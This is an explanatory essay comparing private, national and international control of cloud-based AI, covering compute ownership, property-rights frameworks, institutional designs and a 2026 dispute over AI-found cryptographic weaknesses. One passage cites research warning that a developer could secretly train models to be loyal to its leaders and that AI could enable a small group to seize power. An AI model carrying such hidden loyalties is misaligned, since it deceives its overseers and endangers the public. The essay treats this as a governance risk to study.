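# Who should govern AI held in the cloud: public, international and private models compared

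## What there is to govern and who holds it now

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and most people use them over the internet. A few companies, most of them American, own the buildings, train the systems and set the terms of use. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether that should continue. Some would leave the systems in private hands under ordinary law, while others would place them under a national agency, a group of states or an international organisation. A request to a commercial AI model travels from the user's phone to the chips and back, passing through most of what any of these bodies would have to govern.

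### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi opens ChatGPT, the assistant of the American company OpenAI, and asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The phone encrypts the question and sends it over a mobile network. The network operator cannot read the question, but it can see which service the phone is contacting and can block that service, on its own decision or on a government's order. The company that runs the phone's app store can remove the app.

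The question then reaches software that OpenAI runs, where most of the control over a single conversation lies. The software checks the account, the country and the subscription, and can turn the user away because of any of these. It normally keeps a record of what the user typed. A screening program may look for forbidden subjects, such as help with weapons. OpenAI also places its own standing instructions, which the nurse does not see, ahead of the user's question. These can steer the model away from a topic or towards a certain tone. The company also decides which of its models replies. A free user may get a smaller model than a subscriber gets, and the model may change from one day to the next.

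A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which sit in the memory of many chips at once. A program cuts a user's question into short pieces of text called tokens and turns each into a string of numbers. The chips multiply these by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This arithmetic takes computing power, usually called compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

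The chips that run ChatGPT mostly belong to firms other than OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that OpenAI gets its compute primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. A cloud company rents out computers that its customers reach over a network. It can cut off a customer over an unpaid bill, a breach of contract or a government order, and it knows which machines are running and how much power they draw. Contracts usually forbid the company to read or alter the nurse's answer, and encryption can make doing so difficult, although it is hard to completely shut out someone who physically holds the machine.

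A hospital might instead reach the same model through a cloud company. The large cloud companies all offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and others through their own services, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes. The cloud company then handles the customer's account and much of the record-keeping. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may lack operational control over the chips that serve its model under such arrangements, so it could not, for instance, move them to research.

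The answer returns by the same path as the question, though a second screening program may stop it partway. The developer can keep a copy and, if its terms allow, use it to train later models.

However, much of what the nurse reads was settled months before she asked, when the developer trained the model. The developer ran an enormous body of text, images and computer code through it, adjusting the weights slightly after each poor prediction. Further training made some kinds of answer more likely and others less so. The developer's choices, such as which data to include and which answers to reward, affect every later reply, and neither the cloud company nor the user can fully undo them. Training data is less exclusive than the other ingredients. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the data for frontier models,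 those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, is publicly available on the internet. The expensive part is labelling and annotation by experts, which companies usually commission and keep for themselves.

The same memo, which argues that mid-sized countries should develop AI jointly, lists what a foreign supplier could do to a state that relies on it: restrict, degrade or end the service, withhold the best capabilities, or copy sensitive data that passes through the model. The supplier has these powers because of how the service works, and the list doesn't show how often anyone has used them.

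### Knowledge that users can query but not copy

Cloud-based AI knowledge is the information and abilities in a model's weights and data, which users reach over a network. In a library, by contrast, a reader can take a book off the shelf, see who wrote it, copy a page and find the same words in it ten years later. Even a website sends the visitor's browser a copy of each page, which outsiders can archive and later use to show that the owner altered the text.

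The nurse receives only the answer to her question. The model's weights stay in the data centre, and she cannot look up everything it contains about the two medicines. Another nurse who asks the same question may get different wording or different advice. If the developer replaces the model, neither nurse can consult the old one unless the company keeps it available. Users can save their answers, and someone who collects millions of them can train another model to imitate the first, but neither is close to having the original.

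Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further. Developers of the leading commercial models therefore guard their weights closely. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone may download and run them. Even someone who has the weights can inspect the model only to a limited extent, because weights are numbers, and an engineer cannot read a fact about a medicine in them as they could on a page.

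### Who owns the compute

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count can be misleading. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, and actual performance varies with the task.

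Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that, by this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Industry writers call companies with data centres on this scale hyperscalers. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. The estimates count a company as Chinese if it is based in China, whether or not the state owns its chips.

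Estimates by country also show American dominance, but they disagree more about China. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of global AI compute in 2025, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share was still rising in the first half of 2026, when the country took 78% of new compute, according to 何's (2026) Taipei news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share of the number of chips was higher than its share of compute, at about 18%, because it relies on less powerful chips.

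The three figures for China (15%, 10% and 5%) come from different methods, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The 15% comes from a database of individual supercomputers that evidently misses a great deal, since the memo's total for the entire United States, about 1.08 million H100-equivalents, is a fraction of what Epoch AI attributes to Google alone. The 10% is based on customs records and data on domestic production, and describes where chips end up. The 5% covers only what Chinese companies bought openly, which excludes smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

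Europe has less AI computing power than its wealth would suggest. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to contain less computing power than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They could not identify any major concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

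Governments and universities once owned most of this equipment. The private share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that public capacity grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by 2.7. The supercomputer data used for these numbers has gaps like those behind the 15% figure for China. If the missing machines are mainly private, as the hyperscalers' holdings suggest, the true public share is even smaller. States have recently become more active. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of government-backed projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The tracker counts announced projects, which may be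 large or small and may never open.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their locations. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that just over sixty very large sites, some still under construction in July 2026, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27% of the world's AI compute. Three of the sites were in China. Inspecting every one of these sites would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips, although a few companies could account for most of them.

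### Who uses it

The companies that develop the best-known models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, shown below with each developer's source of compute.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
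| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Uses those of its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Uses those of its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Uses those of its parent, SpaceX |

The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either may have been ahead. The power drawn by OpenAI's data centres rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to answer users. Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example,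 run large models to choose which advertisements and posts people see. A body that took charge of the leading chatbots would therefore probably control only a minority of the world's AI chips.

OpenAI (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026). Both totals are the companies' own, one weekly and the other monthly, and they can't simply be added together because many people use both services.

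### Who pays, and who depends on whom

Most of the money for new compute comes from the same few companies. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, gave their plans for capital spending in 2026, meaning spending on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment:

- Amazon, about $220 billion
- Alphabet, the parent company of Google, up to $205 billion
- Microsoft, about $170 billion
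- Meta, up to $145 billion

In total, these four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from the figure of about $630 billion that *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) gave in February. Goldman (2026) reported that by the end of April the four were spending more than $130 billion in a single quarter. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June that companies and governments worldwide would put almost $1 trillion into data centres during 2026.

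The firms in this business are one another's suppliers, customers, shareholders and rivals. Cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia, and some, Google above all, also design their own. Developers rent the chips, and the cloud companies also earn money by selling the developers' models to their own customers. Anthropic, for example, pays for the compute behind such sales and gives up a share of the revenue. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. SpaceX, which has its own model developer, rents capacity to both. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* describes how Nvidia has become a major investor in the developers and data-centre builders whose demand sustains its chip sales. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

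These dependencies cross borders, so it is hard to say which country "has" AI. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and record separately where a firm has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including plants that assemble and test chips for others. A government may have some power over a company headquartered in its country or a building located there, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

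## What public, global, oversight and control mean

People can mean different things when they say that someone "controls" an AI system. OpenAI, its cloud suppliers and governments each have some control over ChatGPT, but none has full control. The words "public" and "global" are equally vague, and two proposals for "public AI" may give a government very different powers.

### Control as a bundle of rights

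Scholars of property met the same problem in fisheries. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), complained that economists used "common property" for waters that a government owned, waters that a village defended and waters that nobody owned. They replaced the label with five rights that people can hold separately:

- access, the right to enter a fishing ground
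- withdrawal, the right to take fish from it
- management, the right to set rules for its use and to improve it
- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter
- alienation, the right to sell or lease management or exclusion

Salmon fishers in Alaska could enter the fishery, catch fish and sell their permits, but a state commission decided how many permits to issue. At Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, crews agreed among themselves where each could set its net, but they could not keep newcomers away. Communities in Newfoundland decided who could fish for cod and where, but could not sell that authority. Members of a lobster cooperative in Ascension Bay, Mexico, held all five rights and sold or bartered several plots each season.

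For Schlager and Ostrom, the crucial difference is between using a resource and helping to make the rules for its use. A ChatGPT subscriber can ask as many questions as the terms allow, but she has no say in the terms.

The list of rights has to be slightly different for AI. Fishers can see one another's boats, but outsiders cannot see what a developer is training, so inspection has to be a separate right. Management and exclusion usually go together, because the company that designs a service also decides who can have an account. A developer can also give everyone a complete copy of a model's weights and still keep them, which is impossible with a lobster ground.

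| Right | What its holder may do | Who holds it for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Put questions to the model | Account holders, on OpenAI's terms |
| Inspect | See what the developer trains, how it tests the model and what the model can do | OpenAI, and others as far as law or contract allows |
| Veto | Stop a training run, a release or a service, without choosing what replaces it | OpenAI, and in part its cloud suppliers, app stores and governments |
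| Direct | Decide what to build, how it behaves and who may use it | OpenAI |
| Take the profit | Keep the income that remains after costs | OpenAI's owners |
| Sell or release | Transfer the model, or publish its weights | OpenAI |

Oversight is the right to inspect and the freedom to object or report. Control is mainly the right to direct. A veto is a limited form of control because its holder can stop a model but cannot get one built. Different parties can hold different rights. For example, a government might own non-voting shares that pay dividends, while a regulator with no financial stake could block a release.

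Legal rights and actual power can also differ. The state of Maine has always owned the lobster grounds off its coast and lets anyone with a licence fish there. But before 1920, the lobstermen of each harbour decided who could fish nearby, and enforced this by cutting the ropes on intruders' traps. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) describes how many developing countries nationalised land and water that local people had managed by custom. The governments often lacked the money and staff to guard these resources, which in practice became open to anyone. A public body that acquired a frontier model without the engineers to run and secure it could similarly lose control over who used it.

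Schlager and Ostrom argue that people who can exclude others from a resource will often invest properly in it for the long term, even if they can't sell it. Many economists disagree, holding that only an owner who can sell will do so. In Maine, lobstermen on grounds that a harbour still defended caught 60% more lobsters per trap than those on neighbouring open grounds. Their average income was $22,929 a year against $16,449, though the income figures come from only 27 people. This suggests that a public laboratory could invest sensibly in a model that it had no right to sell. But villagers who live off one stretch of coast are weak evidence for how a laboratory would act when it must spend billions of dollars before it produces anything.

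### Four kinds of holder

"Government" and "private", as Hess and Ostrom point out, describe who holds a set of rights and leave open which rights these are. Four kinds of holder matter most for AI:

- A firm answers to its owners, within the law.
- A single state acts through a ministry, an agency or a company that it owns.
- A coalition is a group of states that choose one another as partners and may exclude others. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, all restrict exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China.
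- A universal body is an international organisation that any state may join, such as the International Telecommunication Union.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) objects that a choice between markets and states leaves out communities that write their own rules, such as a cooperative whose members pool their data. These communities could in principle hold any of the six rights. So far they have made the most progress in governing data, because only a few firms and states have enough compute to train frontier models.

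The last three kinds of holder are all public bodies, but only the universal body is open to the whole world. If the American government took over OpenAI, ChatGPT would become public, but the nurse in Nairobi would have no more say in it than she has now. A coalition that excluded Kenya would not give her any more say either. Even in a universal body, her government would represent her, perhaps with a small vote. A private company can serve users in nearly every country while answering to owners in just one country.

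"Public" can also describe a system's purpose or openness. *Public AI*, an essay on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, draws on a report by Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future. It describes public AI as having open and transparent components, a purpose in the public interest, and democratic control. It ranks systems on six levels, from commercial services with some public features to a system that is public from the chips upwards, and accepts that most public projects will continue to depend on commercial compute. A system can have some of the three characteristics without the others. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights provides openness without any democratic control, and an elected government may control a military model that it keeps secret. The essay also criticises "sovereign AI" strategies,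 in which each country tries to build up its own capacity, and favours cooperation between states on AI that the whole world can use.

### Rival and non-rival goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread, and non-rival if it does not, as with a recipe. Economists combine this with a second property, how easily an owner can keep people out, to get four classes of goods. The ordinary examples below come from Hess and Ostrom, and the AI examples are classified by the same two tests.

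| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: doughnuts, chips in a locked data centre | Club goods: country clubs, weights that a developer guards |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, a free computing service that must accept everyone | Public goods: sunsets, weights that anyone may download |

A "public good" in the economic sense does not have to be publicly owned, so a private company can create one by releasing a model.

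Compute is the most clearly rival part of AI, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Suppose a public body owns 10,000 chips. It has 240,000 chip-hours each day and cannot store the ones nobody uses. A laboratory that needs 5,000 chips for a month takes half the chips, leaving half for everyone else. One chip can serve several users at once, but only up to a limit. The body therefore has to ration, whether by price, queue, quota for each member state or a committee that judges applications. Whoever chooses the method has a good deal of power over what people build.

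Unlike chips, weights can be copied at almost no cost, and a hundred states could each run a copy of the same model without leaving less for the others. A public body that holds weights therefore has no need to ration them, but it must decide whom to exclude. It must also protect the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the theft is harder to notice than that of a chip because the original stays in place. Sharing weights doesn't provide the chips to run them, so a poor country with a free copy of a frontier model may still have to rent chips.

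Data falls between rival and non-rival goods. Copying a dataset uses nothing up, but cleaning it, documenting it, checking it for errors and keeping track of people's consent take labour, and an hour spent on one dataset can't be spent on another. Garrido-Merchán concludes that shared data needs rules on who contributes as well as on who may take. A non-rival good can also lose its commercial value when others get it. If a competitor obtains a company's model weights, the company can still run the model, but it loses its lead.

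Hess and Ostrom divide information into ideas, the artifacts that carry them, such as books, and the facilities that store the artifacts, such as libraries. In AI, the ideas are roughly the model's abilities, the artifacts are its weights and data, and the facility is the data centre. Users of a commercial chatbot get some of the model's abilities without its weights or data, so a law that promises "access to AI" has to specify which of the three it means.

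### Three hard cases

Suppose a government pays for a data centre on its own soil and hires a foreign cloud company to run it. The government can sell the building, send inspectors or cut the power, while the company directs the machines day to day. The company's home government also has a claim, because under international law a state has jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, as well as its territory. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

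This case is common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in projects that reportedly involved AI. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total, which is probably an underestimate. The figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, the study measures investment rather than computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

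Cloud companies now sell arrangements intended to reassure such governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service in which customers keep the encryption keys to their data outside Microsoft's cloud and can withdraw them at any time, leaving the data unreadable to the company. This protects the data from inspection but doesn't stop the supplier from turning off the service. In other arrangements, a local firm operates the cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this promise as an admission that an American order could reach those services.

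The European Commission, the European Union's executive, tries to measure these differences when it buys cloud services. Its framework has 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, operations and the supply chain, according to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Suppliers get an overall score and a level, which depends on meeting set thresholds. In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award a contract worth €180 million to four providers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) offers a simpler test. It defines sovereignty as operational control, which it describes as the ability to observe a system, make decisions, validate them and act. A state would fail this test if it owned a data centre but could not keep it running for a week after the foreign company operating it left.

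The second hard case is a model that a public body pays for and then releases for anyone to host, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus. The public body directed the training and still decides what goes into the next version, but it has almost no control over the copies. A company in another country can retrain one, remove its safeguards and sell access to it, and the public body will get none of the profit unless a licence requires a share and a court enforces it. The model is public in its funding and openness, but after release whoever runs each copy controls it. Garrido-Merchán treats choosing how to release a model as an act of governance, and warns that open weights running on privately owned compute leave power concentrated.

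Finally, an inspectorate may have oversight without control, with the right to enter laboratories and publish what it finds but no right to stop anything. Its reports can still matter a great deal if someone else who holds a veto acts on them, such as a government that can withdraw a licence or a customer that can cancel a contract. Otherwise, the developer can ignore them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, likewise depends on states to respond when it reports a violation.

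### Seven types of international institution

Many proposals for international AI bodies borrow the name of a famous organisation without its powers. Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews forty-nine proposals and sorts them into seven types by function. The rights in the last column are inferred from what each type would have to do.

| Type | Existing example | Rights it would hold over AI |
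|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | None, beyond reading what others disclose |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, OECD | None, though members may promise to use their own rights in a certain way |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Usually none directly, since members apply the rules, but sometimes inspection |
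| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspection, and in some proposals a veto |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Limited inspection, mainly to give warning |
| International joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Use, direction and release of whatever it builds |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Use, which it passes on, sometimes with conditions |

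A body's type does not determine how powerful it would be. For instance, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and colleagues proposed an enforcement body that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Turchin and colleagues proposed a much more powerful one, which they compared to a world government for containing AI. Trager and colleagues proposed an international coordination body that would certify countries instead of companies. Other states would then put up trade barriers against uncertified countries, so national governments would keep the veto.

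Joint research varies just as widely. A shared laboratory for safety research would direct only its own work and would need the companies' permission to study their models. Miotti's proposed consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a moratorium barred everyone else from developing AI above a set amount of compute, so it would direct its own models and hold a veto over everyone else's.

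*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into eight functions and groups them into four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus and another would conduct safety research. A third would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, and a fourth would develop frontier AI and distribute access to it. The fourth body would therefore hold both the right to direct a model and the right to decide who uses it, whereas Maas and Villalobos treat research and access as separate types. Ho and colleagues also list control of inputs such as compute as a function. The only international effort they could cite was export controls on semiconductors, so states can evidently hold a veto together without an inspectorate or a shared laboratory.

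Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals are vague about the attributes an institution would need in order to work. Many do not specify, for instance, whether inspectors could enter a building uninvited or who would own the weights.

### Five questions for every model

Private, public and international models differ in who must agree before they can act. A firm can act on its board's decision and a state can pass a law, but an international body needs its founders' consent to exist, and often again for each important decision. Including more states makes agreement slower and can reduce it to whatever the least willing member accepts. Limiting membership speeds up agreement, but the excluded states may refuse to follow the body's rules.

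Institutions differ in what they cost and who pays for them. A panel of scientists needs salaries and an office, while a frontier AI laboratory would compete for chips and staff with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Funding also affects who has influence, since a member that pays half the budget can threaten to leave.

The time needed to create a governing body can be very different from the time it then needs to make a decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but its members agreed on its stronger inspection powers only in 1997. Critics of comparing AI governance to the agency consider that pace far too slow for AI. Once it exists, even a well-designed body might need weeks to approve an order that a data-centre operator could carry out in minutes.

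A public or international body could be captured by several parties, including the companies it regulates, its largest funder, the country that hosts its machines and its own senior staff. Howard, one of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, argues that central control over frontier AI would favour the laboratories that are already powerful. Private control carries a similar risk, because a founder or a government may gain a hold over a company without its customers knowing.

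Shared control can break down when a member defects or when someone who never joined ignores the rules. The fishers of Valença in Brazil kept order in their estuary for decades by drawing lots for the best spots. The government then arranged bank loans for nylon nets, but the fishers did not qualify. Wealthier people bought the nets and sent in hired crews. Schlager and Ostrom recount that fishers were shot, equipment was destroyed, and everyone eventually abandoned the overfished estuary. With AI, the damage from a defection depends on what the departing member can take. A state that leaves a joint project may seize the chips on its territory, and the others lose that computing capacity. If it takes a copy of the model's weights, the others still have theirs, but they can no longer decide how that state uses the model or who else receives it.

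## The arguments for public control and for private control

Governments have long owned or closely regulated water, railways and electricity, because everyone needs them and most households have only one supplier. Many advocates of public AI apply the same reasoning to cloud-based AI knowledge. Their argument has four premises:

- The knowledge is becoming essential.
- Few organisations hold it.
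- The people it affects have no say in how those organisations run it.
- Public bodies would be more accountable.

Someone can agree that a few companies hold essential knowledge and consult nobody about it, and still oppose public control because governments might do no better.

### The case for public control

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but its popularity doesn't show that people need it. If OpenAI closed her account, the nurse in Nairobi could look up her two medicines in a reference book, ask a pharmacist, or use a rival or open-weight model. However, people can come to need a service they once managed without. A hospital that has stopped buying reference books and cut its pharmacy staff would lose more from a sudden cut-off than it would have lost by never using AI. Having the latest model also matters for some work. An older model may explain a drug interaction well enough,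 but a bank that relies on one to find security holes in its software is exposed to attackers who have a better one.

Even if AI is essential, it does not follow that it should be publicly owned. People need food more than they need AI, yet most countries leave farms and shops in private hands, inspecting them and regulating what they may sell.

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Defenders of the companies argue that five is enough for competition, that open-weight models give smaller firms something to build on, and that competition authorities can act against a firm that abuses its position. But AI firms are less independent than their number suggests, because many of them are also one another's suppliers, customers or shareholders. Competition law could loosen some of these ties without changing who owns the models. A state that merged the developers into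 one public body would concentrate AI further.

Users can't vote on a company's terms, but they can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that serves people badly and staying to try to change it. The threat of losing customers gives a company a reason to improve. But only customers can leave, and a job applicant isn't a customer of the model that an employer uses to sort applications. Legislation can protect her, but it works best in markets that the company needs. The European Union can fine a developer that earns a lot there, while a developer might respond to a similar Kenyan law by withdrawing from Kenya.

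Most of the disagreement is about accountability. Citizens can vote a government out, courts can overturn an agency's decisions, and auditors and journalists can often obtain its records. Sceptics of public control answer that an election every few years, fought over taxes, health and much else, gives voters little control over any one agency, and that intelligence agencies work largely in secret. A listed company must publish audited accounts and its customers can sue it, whereas many states limit lawsuits against themselves. Advocates of public control can accept all this and still object that a company's directors answer to the wrong people. Directors who serve their shareholders perfectly may do nothing for a job applicant assessed by the company's AI. A public agency would protect her better if it published its decisions, heard appeals and admitted independent auditors, but a secretive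 one might protect her less than she is protected now.

### The case for private control

AI companies already employ the people who know how to train frontier models, and they have added computing power much faster than public bodies have. Governments have nevertheless run very difficult technical projects, such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Apollo relied heavily on private contractors, and a state could likewise pay today's AI developers to work under its direction. But each of those projects had a fixed goal and a single customer, while AI developers revise their products every few months for more than a billion people. Speed also helps when a company repairs a fault, but it does harm when a company releases a model that nobody has tested properly.

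Several competitors can also limit one another. If one company raises its prices, censors a topic or cuts off a country, customers can go to a rival, and rivals have an interest in exposing its faults. But competition can discourage safety testing, since a developer that spends three more months on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Defenders of private control usually answer that the law can set minimum standards for everyone. They thereby accept that governments should inspect models and perhaps veto them, while leaving companies to direct them.

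The most serious worry about public control is what a state could do with AI. A company that holds a user's conversations can exploit them for advertising, leak them or close the account, but a government that holds them can also arrest the user. Surveillance has so far needed a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people and ran well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. They still could not read or hear everything, whereas AI models could read every unencrypted message on a network.

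Rulers have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems could replace these people, so a small group might seize power without wide support. The paper includes company executives among the possible plotters, because a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to its leaders. Companies have ruled by force before, as the English East India Company did when it raised an army and governed much of India.

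Both American and Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, so private ownership does not keep it from the state. But a government that has to ask a company must involve outsiders, who may refuse, sue or tell the press. This protection is valuable where courts are independent, but weak where the government can jail the company's directors.

### Replacing firms with one government

If the United States took over its leading developers and ran them as one agency, American voters would gain some say over the models, and Congress could write rules for their use. But the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States would gain no say. The takeover would also leave fewer organisations holding frontier models, and the government would have to regulate itself, which it has found difficult. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when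 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

The takeover would therefore only partly meet the case for public control, and only for Americans. It would also increase the danger of state abuse, because the same leaders would command the police, the army and the most capable models, and no outside company could refuse their orders. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that governments already pressure companies in private, and that a law setting out an agency's powers would at least allow public debate. This is an advantage if the legislature writes such a law and the courts enforce it. A government could also run one developer alongside the private ones, which would give citizens a public alternative and preserve competition.

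International control would give other countries a say and make it hard for any member to turn a shared model against its own people or its neighbours unnoticed. However, voters cannot remove an international secretariat, and a universal body would include governments that already repress their citizens. A coalition could exclude those governments, but it would also exclude their people. Private ownership could also include foreigners. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that companies with shareholders around the world might spread the gains from AI more widely than a national project would. The philosopher William MacAskill has compared a single international developer with several alternatives.

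### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, AI companies disclosed a discovery that nearly every government had reason to care about. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who found a fast way to solve one of these problems could read the data it protects. Engineers are now replacing older methods with post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers.

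Some work of this kind was already public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used the Claude Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was choosing new standards and AI could test them.

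Other findings did affect methods in use, and the companies kept the details secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years early.

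Neither the companies nor the government said which methods were weak or how weak they were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described how people online, lacking these details, spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies' private assessment was that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough compute.

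Accounts differ about what the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to do. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also said the agency was considering restrictions that would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at important findings, and limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

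VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not tell whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. Johnson read the statement as opposing limits on the companies' research, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results.

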